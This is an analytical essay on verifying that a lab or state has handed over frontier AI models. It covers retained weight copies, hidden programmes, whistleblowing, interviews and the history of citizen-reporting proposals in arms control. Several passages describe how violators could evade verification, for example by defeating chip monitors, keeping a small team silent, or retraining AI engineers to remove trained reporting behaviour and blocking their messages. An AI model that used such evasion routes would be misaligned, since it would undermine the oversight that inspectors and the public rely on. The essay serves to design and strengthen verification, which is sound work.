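# Informants, interviews and the tracking of researchers in verifying AI handovers

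## What a handover of AI control has to prove, and what insiders know

A handover of AI control transfers authority over frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, from a laboratory or state (the outgoing holder) to another body (the custodian). The custodian receives the models, chips and code, and usually many of the staff. Rivals may slow or stop their own work because of the handover, so they will want someone to check that it is genuine and complete. An inspectorate, probably an international one, does this checking.

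Handovers of this kind are still hypothetical, but *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) works through one in detail. In its scenario, the US government pulls the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area) into a single project under its direct control. It might do this under the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept defence contracts. By monopolising computing power this way, the government could in effect ban private frontier training without formally nationalising any company. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether this is likely or wise. The private laboratories would be handing over control, and the government would want to know that none of them had kept anything back. If the government later passed the project to an international body,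 every other state would want to know the same about the US government.

### Three claims to check

The outgoing holder has to make good three separate claims:

1. **Full transfer.** Everything it declared has reached the custodian.
2. **No retained copy.** It has kept no copy of the model and no way of getting into the systems it gave up.
3. **No hidden programme.** No team is carrying on AI development for it in secret.

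Nuclear inspectors make a similar distinction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, starts from the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether a state's declarations are correct and then whether they are complete. Verifying full transfer is mostly a matter of correctness, which the inspectorate can check by going through a list, while the claims about copies and programmes concern completeness and require it to satisfy itself that something does not exist.

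Failure to verify any one claim also undermines the others. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator who wants to avoid detection will try to get past whichever check is least likely to catch it, so the whole arrangement is roughly as strong as its weakest part. For example, a flawless audit of the transferred chips is of little use if someone can carry the model out in a bag.

### Why instruments leave gaps

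Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, so a copy would fit on a drive carried in a rucksack. A two-terabyte drive costs about $90, according to a storage estimate in the RAND paper. Ordinary training also leaves copies in many places, because developers run many instances of the weights on different hardware and save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model, throughout. Barnett argues that even with tamper-proof logs of the entire run, someone might extract the weights by reading physical signals from the hardware, which would be much easier for the developer than for an outside thief. He calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

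The IAEA can resolve an ambiguous finding by counting the nuclear material again, though this is slow and expensive. But recounting model weights can't show whether someone has copied them, because copying leaves the original in place.

Running the copy also takes little hardware. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation), but according to Barnett, a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it is difficult to monitor every copy of a deployed model, because the monitors must first know where all the copies are. They find it promising to keep the weights inside one heavily secured data centre and watch that closely. A custodian could sensibly do this from the first day of a handover, but it would not recover a copy that left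 the year before.

Research can be just as hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100s, a type of data-centre chip. That is more than an ordinary consumer owns, but Scher considers it small enough to be effectively undetectable. But many ideas that do well in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a hidden programme seriously trying to advance the frontier would need to test its ideas on more chips, which would make it easier to find.

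Baker and colleagues rate the physical footprint of the main inputs to AI as relatively large for chips and electricity, medium for skilled people, and small for data and algorithms. If the outgoing holder has hidden its chips, the skilled people are probably the most visible thing left. Some arms-control writers reasoned similarly about hidden weapons in the 1950s and proposed "inspection by the people".

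### Where people fit among the six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own if states built it fully. Three monitor chips. Security features inside the chips could record what they run, network taps could intercept the data sent between them, and analog sensors could measure properties such as power draw to compare with the owner's account of the work done. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews of personnel, and national intelligence activities, which all rely on it being hard for a large group to collude without a leak.

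The chip-based layers are mostly unfinished, and the RAND team expects violators to be able to get around them until research makes substantial progress. The personnel layers need no new technology. They also protect the technical layers, because tampering with chips or sensors requires people, who could report it. One of the team's interviewees, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said that many people in a company would by default notice a change to an existing chip's design.

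The paper describes the effectiveness of all three personnel layers as unclear, because whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well they lie. It also calls the six layers "largely independent", which seems too strong for these three. A small, well-vetted group under close surveillance by its own side could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and human spying at once, though intercepted communications might still expose it.

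### Four ways for a person to reveal something

An insider is anyone who learns of a violation through their work, whether they train models or order cables. That knowledge can come out in four ways, which differ in what the person intends.

A whistleblower deliberately reports a violation. An interviewee answers an inspector's questions and may unintentionally reveal something, perhaps because two accounts don't match. A tracked researcher doesn't have to say anything, because their movements can be informative, as when a well-known specialist drops out of sight or turns up in a country that refuses inspections. A spy passes secrets to the rival state that recruited them.

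The six layers do not list tracking separately, but Barnett suggests in his paper that governments could enforce limits on research by tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. He argues that the number of people who can meaningfully advance the frontier is still fairly small, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret project unnoticed. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the relevant population, within a range of thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted.

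Spying differs from the other three because it can work without the outgoing holder's cooperation. Baker and colleagues would leave it to national agencies, partly because states would run new risks if they authorised an international body to spy on them. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies, but third parties find such evidence hard to check.

Writers on the subject don't always keep these roles apart. Scher, for instance, lists interviews with researchers both as a separate method and as part of intelligence gathering. The difference matters to the person being interviewed, because an engineer who suspects that an inspector's interview is really a recruitment attempt by a foreign intelligence service has good reason to say as little as possible.

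### Who would know

Baker and colleagues list the employees who would have information about each type of violation of a rule on large-scale AI. Carried over to a handover, the list looks roughly like this:

| Insider | Incomplete transfer | Retained copy | Hidden programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | Those who worked on a model that is missing from the declaration, or whose declared history is false | Those who made the copy or use it | Those who work on it, and those who alter permitted work to disguise it |
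| Executives and officials | Those who order or approve the false declaration | Possibly none, if a few staff act alone | Those who deliberate on it, order it or coordinate it |
| Data-centre staff | Managers who know which machines stayed behind | Anyone who notices a large outgoing transfer of data | Construction, maintenance, security and cluster-management staff |
| Suppliers | Vendors who delivered more chips than the holder declared | Probably none | Sellers of chips, energy and other equipment |
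| Finance, procurement and legal staff | Those who keep asset lists and contracts | Probably none, unless the group rents chips | Those who handle the payments, purchases and contracts |

The column on hidden programmes closely follows the RAND paper. The column on retained copies is much more speculative, because the paper covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and a stolen copy needs far less.

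If the outgoing holder also had to fool monitoring devices at the hardware level, it would probably need specialists in hardware security, of whom there are few. One academic told the RAND team that the United States has 100 to 200 such researchers, including graduate students. Another estimated that Europe has 200 or more serious researchers. An inspectorate might be able to identify most of the leading researchers and give each a chance to talk.

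Potential informants include employees who are unaware of any violation because, as Baker and colleagues note, they may still know something that contradicts a declaration. For example, an engineer may remember a checkpoint that is missing from the inventory without realising that this is evidence. The teams are also large. Published contributor lists include 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and they probably leave out most of the people who build or supply data centres.

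### What changes when the aim is a handover

These verification proposals concern limits on AI development, which are a different problem from handovers. Scher and Thiergart consider agreements such as a cap on the size of training runs, and Scher deals with bans on certain research. He uses a draft treaty as his framework, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), whose first article commits each party not to develop or seek to develop superintelligence. Agreements like these require the parties to refrain from something, but not to give up a model they already have.

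Much of this work carries over to hidden programmes, since a secret project looks much the same whether it breaks a ban or betrays a handover. It carries over less well to retained copies, because finding them requires an account of the past. Inspectors enforcing a development limit mainly check what happens after the rules begin. Scher's interviews, for example, aim to find out whether a researcher did restricted work after the restrictions took effect. Inspectors verifying a handover have to establish which models existed beforehand, where the copies went and who had access to them, during a period when they had nobody on site. Barnett raises the same worry about dangerous models in general, that weights may have left before any surveillance began. The outgoing holder kept the records from that period and may have had reason to edit them. It cannot edit what its staff remember, although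 it can put pressure on them.

A handover also changes whom the staff work for. Under a development limit, a potential whistleblower normally still works for the organisation they would be reporting. After a handover, many of the people who built the model work for the custodian. Their old employer no longer controls their pay or promotion, which ought to make them freer to speak.

Staff who moved know about the past, so they can help with missing models and retained copies, but they may know nothing about a programme that started after they left. The people who know about it stayed behind. If the outgoing holder is a state, changing jobs may not free staff from its influence, because it can still put pressure on them as citizens and on their families.

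### Two cases

Suppose a laboratory with 300 technical staff, about as many people as are on the GPT-4 contributor list, hands its model to a custodian. The laboratory declares everything, transfers everything it declared, and states that it has kept nothing.

In case A the statement is false because six people have kept a copy. They need a drive and access to a small cluster. Most of the entries in the table's retained-copy column don't apply to them, because they have almost no suppliers and perhaps no executive knows. Baker and colleagues think the personnel layers are unlikely to be robust against use on this scale because it takes so few people. They also think analog sensors do no better, since small deployments can fall within the margin of error.

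In case B the copy is gone, but 150 people, equal to half the old technical staff, continue a hidden programme. They need a data centre, power, chips, a payroll and an explanation of where they go to work. Builders, vendors and accountants each see part of the programme. If each person who knows is about equally willing to talk, a leak is much more likely than in case A.

The figure of 150 is based on people still doing most of the research. Scher expects AI systems to take over much or perhaps all of it. Once they are good enough, a secret project would need chips but few or no expert researchers. Baker and colleagues think some people would remain even then, as leaders, overseers and the staff who build and maintain data centres. The research team in case B could then shrink towards the six of case A, and an inspectorate would depend mainly on the builders, suppliers and finance staff to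 learn of the project.

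## The first proposals for inspection by the people, 1956 to 1993

In the 1950s a few American arms-control writers worked on the problem of case B, for missiles rather than AI models. A government could hide a missile factory, but it would need thousands of people to build, staff and supply it. Most verification plans at the time called for inspectors to examine plants, mines and test sites. These writers wanted an inspectorate to look for people who knew about a violation and persuade them to report it.

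### Bohn and the search for knowledge

In *Societal Verification* (1993), the physicist Joseph Rotblat traces the idea of inspection by the people to Lewis Bohn, who wrote a memorandum on it for RAND in 1956, and to Seymour Melman, who taught industrial engineering at Columbia University. Bohn and Melman worked independently, according to Portnoy's *Arms Control Procedure* (1971).

Bohn wrote about "non-physical" inspection, which looks for knowledge of a violation "in the minds of human beings" (quoted in Bansak 2012) rather than for physical evidence such as buildings, chemicals or seismic waves. *Psychological inspection* (1960), a RAND paper, describes the same approach, with inspectors concentrating on people at various levels who knew of a violation. The paper presents the method as a supplement to physical inspection and recommends it mainly for its breadth. A seismograph can detect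 little besides explosions, but somebody knows about almost any forbidden activity, so the same method could be used for whatever limits a treaty contained.

By 1961 Bohn wanted every government that joined an arms-control agreement to be required to make it a domestic crime to violate the agreement or to keep information about a violation secret from the international agency. Governments would also have to publicise these laws, and Bohn would have treated a failure to do so as a major violation of the treaty. Inspectors could easily check for this publicity by reading the newspapers. Bohn also favoured financial and other rewards for people who came forward.

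Portnoy doubted that the criminal penalty would achieve much. A government that bans secrecy about weapons while secretly making them gives its citizens contradictory instructions, and he expected them to do nothing, especially if changed circumstances seemed to justify the violation. The same government would also be responsible for prosecuting anyone who kept its secret. Both problems are smaller when a private laboratory hands over to its own government, because the government then has a strong reason to enforce the law.

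### Melman's count of the workforce

Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, came to the idea by working out what physical inspection would miss. He had specialists assess whether inspectors could control the production of each part of a long-range missile. They could for some parts, such as precision gyroscopes, which had to be machined to millionths of an inch on equipment that few factories had. But radio shops sold the components for electronic guidance systems, and many rocket fuels used common chemicals. Aerial photographs could show where a factory was, but an underground launch site would be as hard to spot as a manhole cover from 50,000 feet.

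Weapons made before inspection began were harder still to account for, and they are the study's closest parallel to a retained copy. Inspectors could ask each government to declare its stocks, but a government could forge the records behind the declaration. Two contributors tried to estimate the past output of a cooperative plant in the American Midwest from its inputs, and found that the error could well be larger than inspectors could accept. Melman called the problem "substantially unsolved". He had also asked three "evasion teams" to devise ways of cheating. One team thought the method most likely to succeed was hiding weapons while disarmament was still being phased in, and Melman agreed.

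Every large violation, however, needed labour. Melman estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any one of the world's larger land areas, assuming that about half of those launched got through. An intercontinental missile cost about $2 million to make, and an hour of labour with overheads cost about $5, so each missile took roughly 400,000 hours of work, including the labour in its materials and components. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 200 man-years per missile, or 40,000 to 80,000 for the whole force. He thought a violator would need to finish in about two years, which implies 20,000 to 40,000 people working full time.

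The estimate is crude, since it converts the entire price of a missile into labour, and many of the people counted would not know what they were contributing to. Melman allowed for considerable error and needed only the order of magnitude. With so many people involved, he argued, "defection by even one man" would reveal the effort. The violator had to keep every part of the programme secret because the inspectorate needed to learn of only a few.

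But Melman had also studied two large programmes that stayed secret from the inspectors. In Palestine under British rule, the Jewish underground army ran a network of workshops, some with more than a hundred workers. The British searched roads, ports and houses, and found no more than one per cent of the illegal arms. Former members told Melman that the leaders knew of no proven case of an agent inside the organisation. Weimar Germany rearmed in secret although part of the population opposed it. Many Germans regarded anyone who helped the Allied inspectors as a traitor.

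Melman concluded that popular support had protected both programmes, so an inspectorate would have to win the public over. His arithmetic shows that one defector would be enough, but whether one appears depends on what the workers think of the treaty and whether they know what they are making. Manufacturers often kept workers ignorant of this, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had done so on a large scale.

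His plan tried to deal with both difficulties. The treaty would explicitly require citizens to report violations to the inspectorate. The inspectorate would be guaranteed newspaper space and broadcasting time to explain why the treaty mattered and what to look out for, such as parts made to unusually fine tolerances, university workshops producing military components, or certain kinds of accident. It would protect informants, if necessary by helping them move abroad, and would post test letters to itself to check that mail from the public was getting through.

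Melman doubted that much of this would work in the Soviet Union and its allies. Workers there had no independent organisations, and the authorities had long trained people to keep information secret. Few could criticise the government without fearing serious reprisal. If these conditions continued, he wrote, inspectors would have to rely almost entirely on their own monitoring. A government that regularly used terror might be able to compel silence even from a population that resented the secret programme. He hoped that an inspectorate which kept inviting people to cooperate might help make cooperation possible, but he had no example of this.

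He also had to consider very small groups, because one evasion team had proposed a weapons system that six men could operate. He replied that six men could not fight a military campaign without the help of at least part of a population. The six people in case A would need no such help, so his reply is less reassuring about them.

### What people said they would do

To find out whether the public would cooperate, the Columbia sociologist William Evan commissioned a poll for Melman's study. In March 1958 the Gallup organisation, its foreign affiliates and a Japanese newspaper interviewed 3,629 people in six countries. They asked three questions:

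1. Would you favour a worldwide organisation that made sure, by regular inspections, that no nation made atom bombs, hydrogen bombs or missiles?
2. Would you favour making it each person's duty to report any secret attempt to make them?
3. If you knew that "someone" in your country was secretly attempting to make forbidden weapons, would you report this to the organisation's local office?

| Country | People interviewed | Favour inspection | Favour a duty to report | Would report personally | Yes to all three |
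|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% | 56% |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% | 44% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% | 57% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% | 71% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% | 60% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% | 72% |

Later writers have tended to overstate these results. Portnoy, for instance, writes that a large majority in every country was willing to take part personally, but in Britain only half were. The Japanese and Indian samples were also unrepresentative, since 43 per cent of the Japanese respondents were college graduates and the Indian sample contained 189 men and 61 women.

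In the United States, support rose from one question to the next, although Evan had expected it to fall because respondents had to commit to more each time. Americans who opposed inspection often said that the Russians couldn't be trusted. Those who would report a violation spoke of obeying the law, which suggests that many of them were picturing an ordinary lawbreaker.

Portnoy objects to the poll because nobody knows how many respondents thought "someone" might include their own government, or a person acting with its authority. Evan meant the third question to set loyalty to the nation against loyalty to an international body, but a respondent who imagines a criminal gang faces no such conflict. Melman considered evasion by a government, or part of one, the more serious danger, and the poll provides little evidence about who would report that. The poll is more relevant to a handover by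 a private laboratory, whose employees could report evasion without acting against their own state.

Writers on the subject most often cite the result for scientists and engineers, who would be well placed to recognise a violation. Of the 51 interviewed, 84 per cent said they would report one, compared with 69 per cent of everyone else. But the sample is small, and the comparison pools all six countries. If most of the 51 were American, much of the gap could reflect nationality, since 80 per cent of all Americans interviewed said they would report a violation. The interviewers also did not select people who worked on weapons, whose views may differ from those of other scientists.

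In every country, people who worried more about nuclear war were more willing to report violations. This finding may carry over better to AI, because staff who fear what a hidden AI programme might do could be more willing to report it.

The peace researcher Johan Galtung ran a similar survey in Norway in 1964. According to Portnoy, an overwhelming majority of respondents favoured inspection by the people and said they would take part. But Norway is a small democracy without nuclear weapons, and an inspectorate would need informants more elsewhere.

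Evan recognised that people may not act as they tell an interviewer they would, particularly when the question is new to them and they have no strong view on it. He thought a treaty with the force of law would make reporting feel more legitimate. Melman argued that even half the promised cooperation would be a massive obstacle to secret rearmament.

Leo Szilard, one of the physicists behind the atomic bomb, proposed a test of actual behaviour in *On Disarmament* (Szilard, 1961), a paper for the Pugwash meetings of scientists. The US government would have committees of three to seven people each hide a bomb or rocket. Members would receive a yearly bonus equal to their salary for as long as it stayed hidden, and they could lie, cheat and threaten to protect the secret. Each committee would describe its hiding place in a sealed envelope, which the government would deposit with an international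 commission along with other envelopes that held blank paper. Citizens would earn a reward for finding a bomb, and the government would then identify the matching envelope to prove that the bomb was part of the test.

From time to time, other countries would open a random sample of the envelopes to see how many still described a hidden weapon, and so estimate how long a bomb usually stayed hidden. Szilard assumed that a government hiding bombs for real could do no better than the committees. That is doubtful, because the government could choose more loyal people, and a citizen who finds a bomb in a known game betrays nobody by reporting it. He partly allowed for this by letting the committees tell gullible citizens that the country really needed the weapons. Even so, the game would produce evidence about behaviour, which the polls did not. In a handover, an inspectorate could try something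 similar by leaving copies of a harmless model off the inventory and seeing whether staff reported them.

### A treaty clause and a Soviet answer

Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, two American lawyers, drafted actual treaty language. Their book *World Peace Through World Law* proposed a revised United Nations Charter, with a UN Inspection Service to supervise disarmament. Rotblat reproduces the two sections on citizens' reports, which contain four provisions:

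- Anyone with information about a violation must report it to the Inspection Service immediately.
- The General Assembly must make regulations for rewarding informants.
- It must also provide for asylum for them and their families.
- No nation may penalise, directly or indirectly, a person or organisation that supplies information.

The duty covers "any person", so it would apply to officials as well as ordinary citizens. Unlike Bohn's proposal, these sections set no punishment for staying silent. They also protect organisations, so in a handover a chip supplier or construction firm could report what it knew without exposing an individual employee. The ban on indirect penalties seems wide enough to cover a lost job or a refused passport. It would be hard to enforce, though, because a government that had already broken the treaty by hiding weapons might break it again by punishing the person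 who reported them.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev publicly accepted the idea in September 1960. At a question-and-answer session, a scientist asked whether he would agree to make the whole population an inspection force that reported violations to an international agency. According to a *New York Times* report that Portnoy quotes, Khrushchev gave his solemn assurance that he accepted the proposal on behalf of the Soviet government, and said he was ready to sign it at any time.

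Szilard discussed the matter with Khrushchev on 5 October and held further private conversations in Moscow in December. He became convinced that the Soviet government would seriously consider creating conditions in which Americans could rely on Soviet citizens to report violations. He had reached no final conclusion on whether it could create them, but he thought further work would probably produce a favourable one.

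Under Szilard's plan for the United States, the president would tell Americans that any hidden bombs must be the work of over-zealous agencies, and that finding and reporting them was a patriotic duty. Szilard thought a similar speech by the Soviet leader might confuse Soviet citizens, who would find it hard to believe that any agency would disobey the government. Someone who found a hidden bomb would then probably assume that the government wanted it there. Khrushchev's promise did not address this problem, and no treaty ever tested it. Portnoy thought that perhaps the only accurate way to find out how governments would respond was to propose the scheme to them.

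### Portnoy's four conditions

Portnoy turned the earlier proposals into four conditions that any system of popular reporting has to meet:

1. Enough people must be willing to report violations.
2. They must have a secure and readily available way of reaching the authority.
3. A willing person must be likely to learn of a violation and to recognise it as one.
4. The authority must be able to find out whether a report is true.

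He expected willingness to be the hardest to secure. Writers had suggested rewards and a right to resettle abroad, but he could not see how anyone would deliver these if a hostile government objected. Fear of prosecution, informal repression and ostracism might also keep people quiet. He put more trust in people seeing that the agreement served their own interests and their country's.

He also cites a study of arms-control agreements made between 1919 and 1939, which found that violations were more common under agreements one side had imposed, such as the Treaty of Versailles, than under those the parties had negotiated freely. A government that compels a laboratory to hand over its models should therefore expect less help from the staff than one that has persuaded them.

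Portnoy was more hopeful than Melman about Soviet citizens. He saw no reason to think that they, and especially their scientists, would be less likely to support inspection by the people than citizens elsewhere, and he cited writers who believed that an autocracy would produce more informants than a democracy. But Melman worried mainly about fear of reprisal, which people can feel however much they dislike their government.

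Galtung had suggested giving every household a free radio transmitter and receiver, tuned to the authority's wavelength, as the channel. Portnoy thought the ordinary post would do and would intrude less on national sovereignty.

The stricter an arms agreement is, the fewer people a serious violation needs, and the fewer would know of it. If the United States and the Soviet Union each kept more than 1,000 missiles on land and more than 500 under water, neither could build enough extra weapons to upset the balance without many thousands of its citizens becoming aware of the scheme. If a treaty abolished all nuclear weapons, a small group of scientists and politicians might put together three or four warheads that fitted into suitcases. A handover is among the strictest agreements, because keeping a single copy violates it.

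Portnoy worried that false reports, whether mistaken or deliberate, could overwhelm the authority, and that ambiguous ones could set off repeated international crises. He proposed screening reports in stages to reduce both risks. He also wanted governments to use inspection by the people only to supplement conventional methods until they had gained confidence in it.

He thought inspection by the people was especially good at detecting research and production, which conventional methods mostly missed because they concentrated on tests and deployed weapons. People could also report what a weapon could do, as well as how many there were. His example was a proposed ban on missiles with several independently targeted warheads. Satellite photographs could not show how many warheads a missile carried, but the people who worked on it would know. Similarly, a power sensor may show that an AI cluster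 is busy, while an engineer can say which model it is running.

### Why interest faded

By the time Portnoy wrote, politicians and academics had almost completely ignored the idea for years. He found no hint of it in a 1968 book that tried to examine every verification procedure discussed in disarmament negotiations since the Second World War.

Rotblat attributes this to politics. The proposals were part of the debate on "general and complete disarmament", a UN agenda item from 1959, and they lost their purpose when governments were clearly not ready for such a radical change. The Cold War then intensified and the United Nations lost standing. Bansak also mentions the Cold War, and adds that reconnaissance satellites gave verification a new focus.

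The satellites probably mattered a great deal, because they let a government photograph its rival's missile sites without an agreement to let anyone in, and without giving its own citizens a right to inform on it. They also suited the agreements under discussion by 1971 well, since these concerned numbers of launchers.

### Rotblat's case for citizen's reporting

The end of the Cold War persuaded Rotblat that the time was right for the idea. He called it societal verification, meaning that the whole community, or broad groups within it, would monitor a treaty, rather than technology and teams of experts. Its main form was citizen's reporting, in which people tell an international authority about attempted violations in their own country. He also wanted scientists to act as watchdogs, partly by keeping a register of colleagues and where they worked.

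Rotblat argued for the complete elimination of nuclear weapons. He wrote that verification that is 90 to 95 per cent effective is generally acceptable for other weapons. But a state that kept even a few nuclear weapons in a disarmed world might be able to blackmail everyone else, so the error had to be close to zero, and he did not expect technology alone to achieve that. An inspectorate looking for retained copies of an AI model has much the same problem.

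He gave two reasons for expecting citizens to make up the difference. First, a secret arsenal needs many specialists and complex facilities, so a government has many people to worry about. Second, the public associates nuclear war with the end of civilisation, so people would do their utmost to prevent it. Only the second reason could apply to a retained copy like the one in case A.

Like Bohn, Rotblat wanted the treaty to require changes in national law, but he described reporting as a right as well as a duty. Under his proposal, passing security information to an international body would no longer be treason, and national law would provide for it. When critics objected that this infringed sovereignty, he replied that countries give up some sovereignty in every treaty, and that Britain had accepted the precedence of European Community law. He suggested putting a reporting clause in every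 new treaty to see whether governments would accept it.

He did not think a change in the law would be enough, because reporting on one's own government goes against traditional loyalties. People would also need considerable education and, eventually, a "loyalty to mankind" that extended loyalty to the nation, much as national loyalty extends loyalty to family and community. He believed that scientists already felt this loyalty to a large extent. His evidence that enough people would report was the 1958 poll, which he interpreted rather generously. He said, for example, that men and women answered alike, although in India 69 per cent of men and 44 per cent of women said they would report a violation. He did suggest repeating the survey, this time including the former Soviet countries and states that wanted nuclear weapons.

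Rotblat considered how his proposal would work in Iraq under Saddam Hussein. If Iraq refused to sign the treaty, other states would take this as a declaration that it meant to acquire nuclear weapons, and would respond with sanctions and import controls. If it signed, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory where citizens could report violations, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. However, the police could still watch who entered the offices. Rotblat accepted that inspectors would need to be much more vigilant in countries without democracy.

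By 2012 the idea had attracted some renewed interest, under the similar name "social verification". Bansak relates this interest to violations becoming harder to see. Nuclear arsenals were shrinking, future treaties might cover small tactical weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no verification system. He hoped that smartphones and social media would let far more people take part. Whole populations might help monitor a ban on nuclear tests by installing an earthquake-detecting app, and software could search social media for signs of a violation. Rose Gottemoeller, then the senior arms-control official at the US State Department, also raised the possibility of using sensors in mobile phones, but warned of technical, legal and political barriers.

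These tools extend what outsiders can observe. A phone may detect the tremor from an underground explosion, but not someone copying a model's weights. To detect copying, an inspectorate would still need the formal reporting and whistleblowing systems that Bansak lists among the less high-tech options.

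## Whether a hidden programme would leak

The proposals for inspection by the people all rely on the argument that a large secret programme would leak. It has four premises:

1. A serious violation needs many people.
2. Enough of them know what they are part of.
3. At least one of those who know will report it.
4. The report gets out in time to make a difference.

Portnoy's conditions for popular reporting are similar, but he was asking what an inspectorate would have to arrange. Assigning numbers to the premises also gives an estimate of how likely a leak is.

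### A formula for the chance of a report

Suppose every insider who knows of a violation has the same chance, q, of reporting it within a year. This is the reporting rate. An insider then stays silent for the year with probability 1 - q. If n insiders know and each decides independently, the chance that all of them stay silent for t years is 1 - q multiplied by itself nt times. The chance of at least one report is whatever is left:

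P = 1 - (1 - q)^(nt)

In case A six people keep a copy of the model, and in case B 150 people continue a hidden programme. The formula gives these results:

| Reporting rate | Case A, one year | Case B, one year | Case A, five years | Case B, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 78% | 26% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 14% | 3% | 53% |

Both reporting rates are illustrative, and the result for case B depends heavily on which is closer to the truth. A report becomes more likely than not within six months at a rate of 1%, but only after more than four and a half years at 0.1%.

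Since n and t only appear multiplied together, 30 people over five years are as likely to produce a report as 150 people over one. But people who leave the programme still know about it. If a fifth of the team in case B were replaced each year, 270 people would know by the fifth year, and the chance of a report within five years, at a reporting rate of 0.1%, would rise from 53% to 65%. A violator therefore has a reason to keep the same staff.

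The formula covers deliberate reports only. Accidents, careless answers in interviews and intercepted messages would add to the chance of discovery.

### How many people it takes

Baker and colleagues counted the people named on contributor lists, which give a rough idea of how many people a frontier model needed in 2023 and 2024. The last two columns below show the formula's results for those counts over one year at a reporting rate of 0.1%, as if everyone listed had known of a violation.

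| Model | Core contributors | All contributors | Chance of a report, core only | Chance of a report, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 | 8% | 25% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 | 20% | 41% |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 | 51% | 71% |

The three developers defined "contributor" differently, and OpenAI's list seems to omit the Microsoft staff who helped with the infrastructure. The lists also describe teams that built a model from scratch, but a hidden programme that started from a retained copy could skip much of that work.

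The counts are also becoming a poor guide to the future as AI takes over more of the research. Scher expects this shift to be substantial within the next several years. He adds that AI systems are much harder to detect than human researchers and trivial to copy, especially small models that run on consumer hardware.

Suppose AI did nine tenths of the work in case B, so that 15 people could run the programme instead of 150. At a reporting rate of 1%, the chance of a report within a year would fall from 78% to 14%. Keeping all 150 people but lowering the reporting rate to 0.1% would have about the same effect.

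Concealment can increase the number of people who know about a programme. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that hides a data centre from satellites by building it underwater. It might have to hire one of the few companies that have done this before, and the company's staff would then know something about the project. Burying the data centre or disguising it as another kind of building would probably still cost more and involve more accomplices than building one openly. Case A avoids this problem because a few chips don't need hiding from satellites.

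AI systems that replace human insiders might also replace them as informants. Baker and colleagues suggest that rules could require developers to train all automated AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. But people could remove this training or never carry it out. The RAND team replies that those people would themselves be potential whistleblowers. However, there may be very few of them. An outgoing holder that kept a copy of the weights can retrain them, and in case A the six people who took the copy could do this themselves.

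Adding more AI systems would not help much either. Copies of one model share the same training, so if the violator has removed the reporting behaviour from one, it has removed it from all of them. The violator also controls the network the copies run on and could block any message they send. The proposal seems most useful against a holder that keeps using unaltered models, perhaps because it doesn't expect to get caught or because retraining might damage them.

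### Who knows what they are part of

Portnoy mentions an argument that a missile programme could never exclude every potential informant, because even the relatively simple V-2 rocket had more than 80,000 parts. He thinks the harder question is how many of the people making those parts would know about the violation. The number might be particularly small in a closed society like the Soviet Union, where even senior officials had only partial information.

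The Manhattan Project supports his view. It employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, but most of them built or ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and did not know they were helping to make a bomb. In March 1944, a Cleveland newspaper described the secret town at Los Alamos, but its columnist could only guess what the scientists there were doing. The American public learned of the bomb in August 1945, when the government announced that it had dropped one on Hiroshima.

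Soviet intelligence found out about the Manhattan Project much earlier. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass, who all worked at Los Alamos, passed it information about the weapon. The project leaked, but to a rival government with its own reasons for keeping quiet. An inspectorate could likewise hear nothing from a state that learns of another's hidden AI programme, because that state may want to protect its source or may be planning a programme of its own.

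The Manhattan Project is weaker evidence about willingness to report, because it broke no treaty and most of those who understood it supported it as part of a war. It is relevant here mainly because it shows that n can be a small fraction of the payroll.

It is probably harder to hide the nature of the work from AI researchers than from factory workers, since an engineer who trains a large model can usually tell that it is large. But in a handover the engineer would also have to know that the work is unauthorised. The outgoing holder might tell its staff that the custodian had approved a small residual project, or that an exemption covered it. An engineer who believed this would see no reason to report the work, even knowing all the technical facts.

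Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially view some of the claims their employer makes to the inspectors. An engineer could then see that the declaration doesn't mention the project. This might raise n more than general publicity about the agreement would, though a builder or accountant would still need help connecting a line in the declaration with their own work.

### What people say and what they do

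People who know of a violation may keep it to themselves, and it is hard to find out whether they would by asking them, as Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange showed in *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012). An experimenter at a university in Amsterdam asked 149 students, one at a time, to write a statement persuading friends to join a study of sensory deprivation. He said that earlier participants had panicked and hallucinated, but told the students to be enthusiastic and leave this out. The students could report the study to an ethics committee using a form and a mailbox in the next room.

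The psychologists also described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do.

| Response | Predicted for themselves | Actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Write the statement | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 14.1% |
| Report the study | 64.5% | 9.4% |

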